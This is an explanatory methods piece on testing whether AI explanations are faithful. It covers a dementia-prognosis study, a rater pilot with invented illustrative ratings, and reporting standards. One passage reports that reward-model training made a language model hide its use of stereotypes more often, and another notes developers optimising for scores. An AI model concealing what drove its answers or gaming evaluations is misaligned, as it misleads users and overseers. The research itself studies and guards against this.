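Testing a claim about a model's internal states requires intervening on those states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that altering an internal state can confirm or refute a claim about what the state does. Reconstructing the state from its description can't test the claim, because a false description can still contain enough information to reconstruct the state.

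### A medical study that tested claims separately

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* used this approach on a large scale. A model predicted whether people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports for doctors, based on the prediction and on estimates of how much each kind of data had contributed to it. The reports covered 40 patients with complete records. The researcher hid every combination of four costly tests: MRI, a PET scan for amyloid, spinal fluid and genotype.

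Another language model split the reports into claims. Some of them stated whether obtaining a missing test would change the assessment. Doctors would find this useful, and the researcher could check it by restoring the hidden result and running the prediction model again. A change of at least 10 percentage points in the predicted risk counted as a change in the assessment. The table shows how often these claims were right:

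| How the language model wrote the report | Three open models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 39% | 17% |
| Prose, after a prompt that named the missing tests | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 41% | 82% |
| Template, with failed claims sent back for revision | 69% | 99.9% |

The poor results in the first two rows are unsurprising, because the report writers received no information about what the prediction model would do with the missing result. A doctor rating the same sentences would have had the same problem. Restoring the PET scan changed the prediction enough in only 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the prediction model handled missing data, but the claim that a scan would change the assessment sounds sensible for almost any patient.

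In the last row, the same test decided which claims to send back and which final claims were right, so Sonnet's 99.9% shows only that it could follow corrections. Across all four ways of writing, the restored test changed the assessment in about 26% of the cases the open models made claims about, so a writer that always said a missing test would make no difference would have been right about 74% of the time. The open models' 69% may not beat that baseline, which a study of this kind should report.

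Only these claims were tested by an intervention. The researcher checked claims about direction, such as whether a patient's memory score raised the predicted risk, against the estimated contributions. Those estimates contain errors too: on average, they attributed between 12% and 23% of the total contribution to tests that the model had not received. A direction claim could therefore match the estimates and still be false about the model.

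### Whether the study still needs raters

Interventions can test whether an explanation's claims are true, so nobody has to ask a person for an overall faithfulness score. People are still useful for finding the claims, because an intervention can test only claims that have been identified. Language models can find claims too, but the dementia study shows how badly automatic extraction can fail.

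A check of 50 reports found that 27 contained at least one claim that gave the wrong direction for a factor's effect or misstated a fact about the patient. The automatic pipeline flagged none of the 27, and it found direction claims in only three of the 50 reports. Reports often gave the direction through a heading or a list, such as a list of factors that raised the risk, and the pipeline missed these. In a larger sample, the pipeline found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a language model following a detailed protocol found 8,615 about direction alone.

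The failure changed one of the study's conclusions. The pipeline's measurements had indicated that sending failed claims back made the direction claims almost perfectly faithful. When the language model measured faithfulness instead, the open models' direction claims were 88% faithful with this procedure and 87% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

The check of 50 reports also revealed a mistake that the researcher's categories did not cover. Four of the 12 reports on patients with complete data stated that some data were unavailable. Coders who can only tick boxes would probably miss such an error, so they should also be able to describe errors that the categories leave out.

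This evidence does not show that people are better coders than language models, because Claude Fable 5.1 drafted the annotations for the 50 reports and a doctor then reviewed and confirmed them all unchanged. The researcher acknowledges that agreeing with a draft is easier than reaching the same answer independently. A better study would have two people code a sample of explanations from scratch, then use their codings to test a language model that codes the rest.

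People also have a more basic role, because what an explanation claims depends partly on how its intended readers understand it. Only readers can say how convincing it is, and researchers need those plausibility ratings to check that a faithfulness score measures something other than plausibility.

### A pilot with two groups of raters

Some researchers will still want an overall rating, perhaps because an explanation makes several claims of unequal importance. They should run a pilot to find out what influences the ratings. The pilot needs models whose mechanisms the researchers know, and explanations that cover all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful and plausible or implausible.

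Suppose a person with a low income, from a postcode with many defaults, applies at 11.30 p.m. Models A and B both refuse, as does model C, the one that refuses anyone who applies after 11 p.m. The explanation "Income too low" is plausible, and it is faithful for model A but unfaithful for model B. "Applied after 11 p.m." is implausible, but it is faithful for model C and unfaithful for model B. A pilot would need dozens of explanations, since the results for a single pair might depend on its wording. Each rater should see a given explanation with only one model, so that the comparison does not become obvious.

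The researchers randomly assign raters to two groups. One sees only the application, the refusal and the explanation. The other also sees what happened when the researchers changed the factor that the explanation names. Both groups rate faithfulness from 1 to 5. These average ratings are invented:

| Explanation | Text only | With intervention results |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | 4.3 | 4.4 |
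| Plausible and unfaithful | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Implausible and faithful | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Implausible and unfaithful | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| **Effect of faithfulness** | **0.2** | **1.75** |
| **Effect of plausibility** | **2.1** | **0.85** |

The effect of faithfulness is the average difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations of equal plausibility. For the text-only group, it is

[(4.3 − 4.1) + (2.2 − 2.0)] / 2 = 0.2,

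and for the other group it is

[(4.4 − 2.6) + (3.5 − 1.8)] / 2 = 1.75.

The effect of plausibility is the corresponding difference between plausible and implausible explanations. Faithfulness accounts for about 1% of the variance among the four averages in the first group and 81% in the second.

The construct step fails for the text-only results because raters scored a plausible but false explanation (4.1) far above an implausible but true one (2.2). A paper could use these ratings to describe how convincing the explanations were, but not how faithful they were.

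The text-only raters see identical printouts for the faithful and unfaithful versions of each explanation, so the effect of 0.2 could be chance. If it is real, other information must have leaked, such as a file name that identified the model. With 20 explanations in each cell and a standard deviation of 0.8 among the average ratings within a cell, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.55, which includes zero. If the explanations instead came from ordinary models and differed in wording, an effect of 0.2 might reflect visible traces of unfaithfulness. The study would then need about 125 explanations per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

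The second group rated the true but implausible explanation higher (3.5) than the plausible but false one (2.6). This supports the claim that raters who see intervention results can distinguish faithful from unfaithful explanations of models like these. It does not support the validity of ratings that other people make from the text alone.

Plausibility still moved the second group's ratings by 0.85, which is enough to reverse a comparison between models. Suppose 80% of one model's explanations are faithful but all of them sound implausible, while half of another model's are faithful and all of them sound plausible. The expected ratings are

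0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 3.16 for the first model, and

0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 3.50 for the second.

The less faithful model would be rated higher. The researchers could compare only explanations of similar plausibility, or avoid the problem by scoring the tested claims directly.

### Instructions and controls

Clear instructions may reduce the influence of plausibility. Raters could score separately how convincing an explanation is and how accurately it identifies what led this model to its decision. They should first practice on an explanation that sounds strange but is accurate and one that sounds sensible but is inaccurate. Instructions may not be enough, since the doctors in the study by Han and colleagues were swayed by whether an explanation matched their expertise even when they knew its faithfulness score was low.

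Raters also need an "unable to judge" option. In the text-only half of the pilot, it is the correct response to every item, so if only 5% of raters choose it, the other 95% are scoring something other than evidence about the mechanism. Researchers should report the share who choose it alongside the average rating. If 70 of 100 raters say they cannot judge an explanation and the other 30 give it an average of 4.5, reporting only the 4.5 would be misleading. Replacing "unable to judge" with a 3 would be equally misleading, because a 3 means that the explanation is moderately faithful.

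Raters should not see whether the model's answer is correct. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) studied systems that answer questions and list sentences from Wikipedia as support. Two of the control systems they invented listed the same supporting sentences, which other people had marked as correct, but one gave the right answers and the other gave random ones. Participants rated the usability of the first at 0.83 and the second at 0.21. Only five people rated each system, and the lower rating was reasonable because random answers make a system less usable. Still, the gap shows how much the answer can affect ratings when the supporting text stays the same.

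Since experts may work out the answer anyway, the researchers should include equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each cell of the pilot and report the results for right and wrong answers separately.

Every rater should record a judgement before any discussion, and if the discussion leads to revised instructions, new raters should apply them to new explanations. Researchers can also include hidden items with known answers, as the dementia study did when it tested its language-model judge. The judge agreed with the earlier annotations in 92% of cases about whether each of 24 hidden reports contained a direction error. One of the two models that served as judge had also drafted those annotations, so this is weaker evidence than agreement with independent coders would be.

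Negative controls show whether raters are using the intervention results as intended:

- The researchers show model B's results with an explanation from model A. Ratings of "income too low" should fall, because the results now contradict it.
- They show the result of an irrelevant change, such as a different job title. Raters should choose "unable to judge" about as often as the text-only group does.
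- They attach an official-looking table that contains no results. If ratings rise, raters are responding to technical detail.

Researchers who use misleading material should tell participants about it afterwards.

### Using scores for decisions

Kane warns that validating an interpretation does not validate its uses. Suppose a study correctly finds that 95% of a lender's explanations are faithful. This could be a good reason to choose the lender's explanation method over one that scores 80%. But if the unfaithful 5% all conceal the use of postcodes, the score would be a poor reason for a regulator to clear the lender of discrimination. For Kane, rejecting a use does not necessarily invalidate the interpretation, so the 95% could still be accurate.

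When decisions depend on a score, developers also have a reason to raise it, which can weaken its connection with the quality it used to measure. Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on a public leaderboard that ranked question-answering systems by how closely their answers and supporting sentences matched those that people had marked as correct. They had participants rate ten of the submitted systems and compared the ratings with the leaderboard scores over successive 12-month periods. The correlations fell from moderately positive to low or negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

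The evidence for that explanation is limited. The ten systems were spread over several years, so each period has only a few, and chance could produce large swings in the correlation. Later systems may also have been more alike, which would lower the correlation even if the score had not lost its meaning. The participants rated how useful and understandable the explanations seemed, while Schuff and colleagues assumed they were faithful. Their advice to retest scores periodically is still sound, because a check on old systems may not hold for new ones that developers built to score well.

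Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, provide evidence about faithfulness itself. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write responses that a reward model would score highly. In one task, they asked it to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and instructed it not to rely on stereotypes. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model chose the stereotypical pronoun, changed its answer when a neutral word replaced the profession, and did not acknowledge the profession's influence in its reasoning.

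Before this training, 13.7% of explanations were unfaithful. Training with a reward model that received only the text raised the rate to 20.8%. Ferreira and colleagues then repeated the training but gave the reward model a note whenever the intervention showed that the profession had affected the answer. The rate was then 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the rule for adding the note. With another reward model, text-only training made little difference (13.2%), but adding the notes still lowered the rate to about 8%. Results on a mathematics task were weaker, and one version with notes did slightly worse than text-only training.

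This design resembles the pilot's two groups, except that the judges were models and the outcome was what another model learned from their scores. The parallel is imperfect because Ferreira and colleagues added the notes, which stated that the model had used stereotypes, whether or not the explanation disclosed this. The reward model could have lowered its score because the response broke the instructions, without comparing the explanation with the evidence. The experiment therefore shows that intervention results can improve a training signal, but not that the reward model learned to recognise unfaithful explanations.

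Anyone who uses faithfulness scores to choose or train models should repeat the pilot on each new generation of models. They should also keep some intervention tests secret so that developers cannot train models to pass them.

### What to report

A reader should be able to check every step from the score to the conclusion. A paper should therefore include:

- the exact question and everything that raters saw
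- how the researchers chose the cases, and how many explanations and models they used as well as how many raters
- agreement before discussion, as a percentage as well as κ (in the dementia study, 84% agreement about whether reports acknowledged missing tests came with a κ of only 0.23, because most reports did)
- the effects of faithfulness and plausibility, with confidence intervals
- the share of claims that were right and the share of important factors that the explanations mentioned, as separate figures
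- the share of claims that nobody could test
- every intervention planned in advance, including those that failed or gave unwelcome results.

The figure for untestable claims matters because vague explanations could otherwise score well. If nine of an explanation's ten claims were as vague as "your overall profile was weak", getting the tenth right would give it a perfect score. Even a careful pipeline leaves some claims unchecked. In the dementia study, the program that extracted claims could not process 4.2% of the open models' reports, and 6.0% of the claims it did extract went unchecked because they fitted none of the categories.

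The conclusion should go no further than the evidence:

| Evidence available | Claim a paper may make |
|---|---|
| Ratings from the text alone, however closely raters agree | These readers found the explanations convincing |
| Independent codings that agree | Readers understand the explanations to be making these claims |
| Coded claims and one kind of intervention | This share of the tested claims was right about this kind of influence |
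| The same, plus a fixed set of tests for omitted factors | The explanations identify this share of the tested factors that affected the decisions |
| Accurate predictions of the model's decisions on new cases that separate the possible reasons | The explanations help people predict the model on cases like these |
| A pilot in which ratings follow faithfulness when plausibility is held constant | Raters with this evidence can distinguish faithful from unfaithful explanations of models like those in the pilot |
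| The same result on ordinary models, checked by at least two different interventions | The ratings measure faithfulness for these models, in the sense that the interventions test |
| Interventions on internal states that confirm what the explanation says about them | The explanation correctly describes that part of the model's computation |
| A trial of the decision itself, repeated after developers have optimised for the score | The scores are suitable for making this decision |
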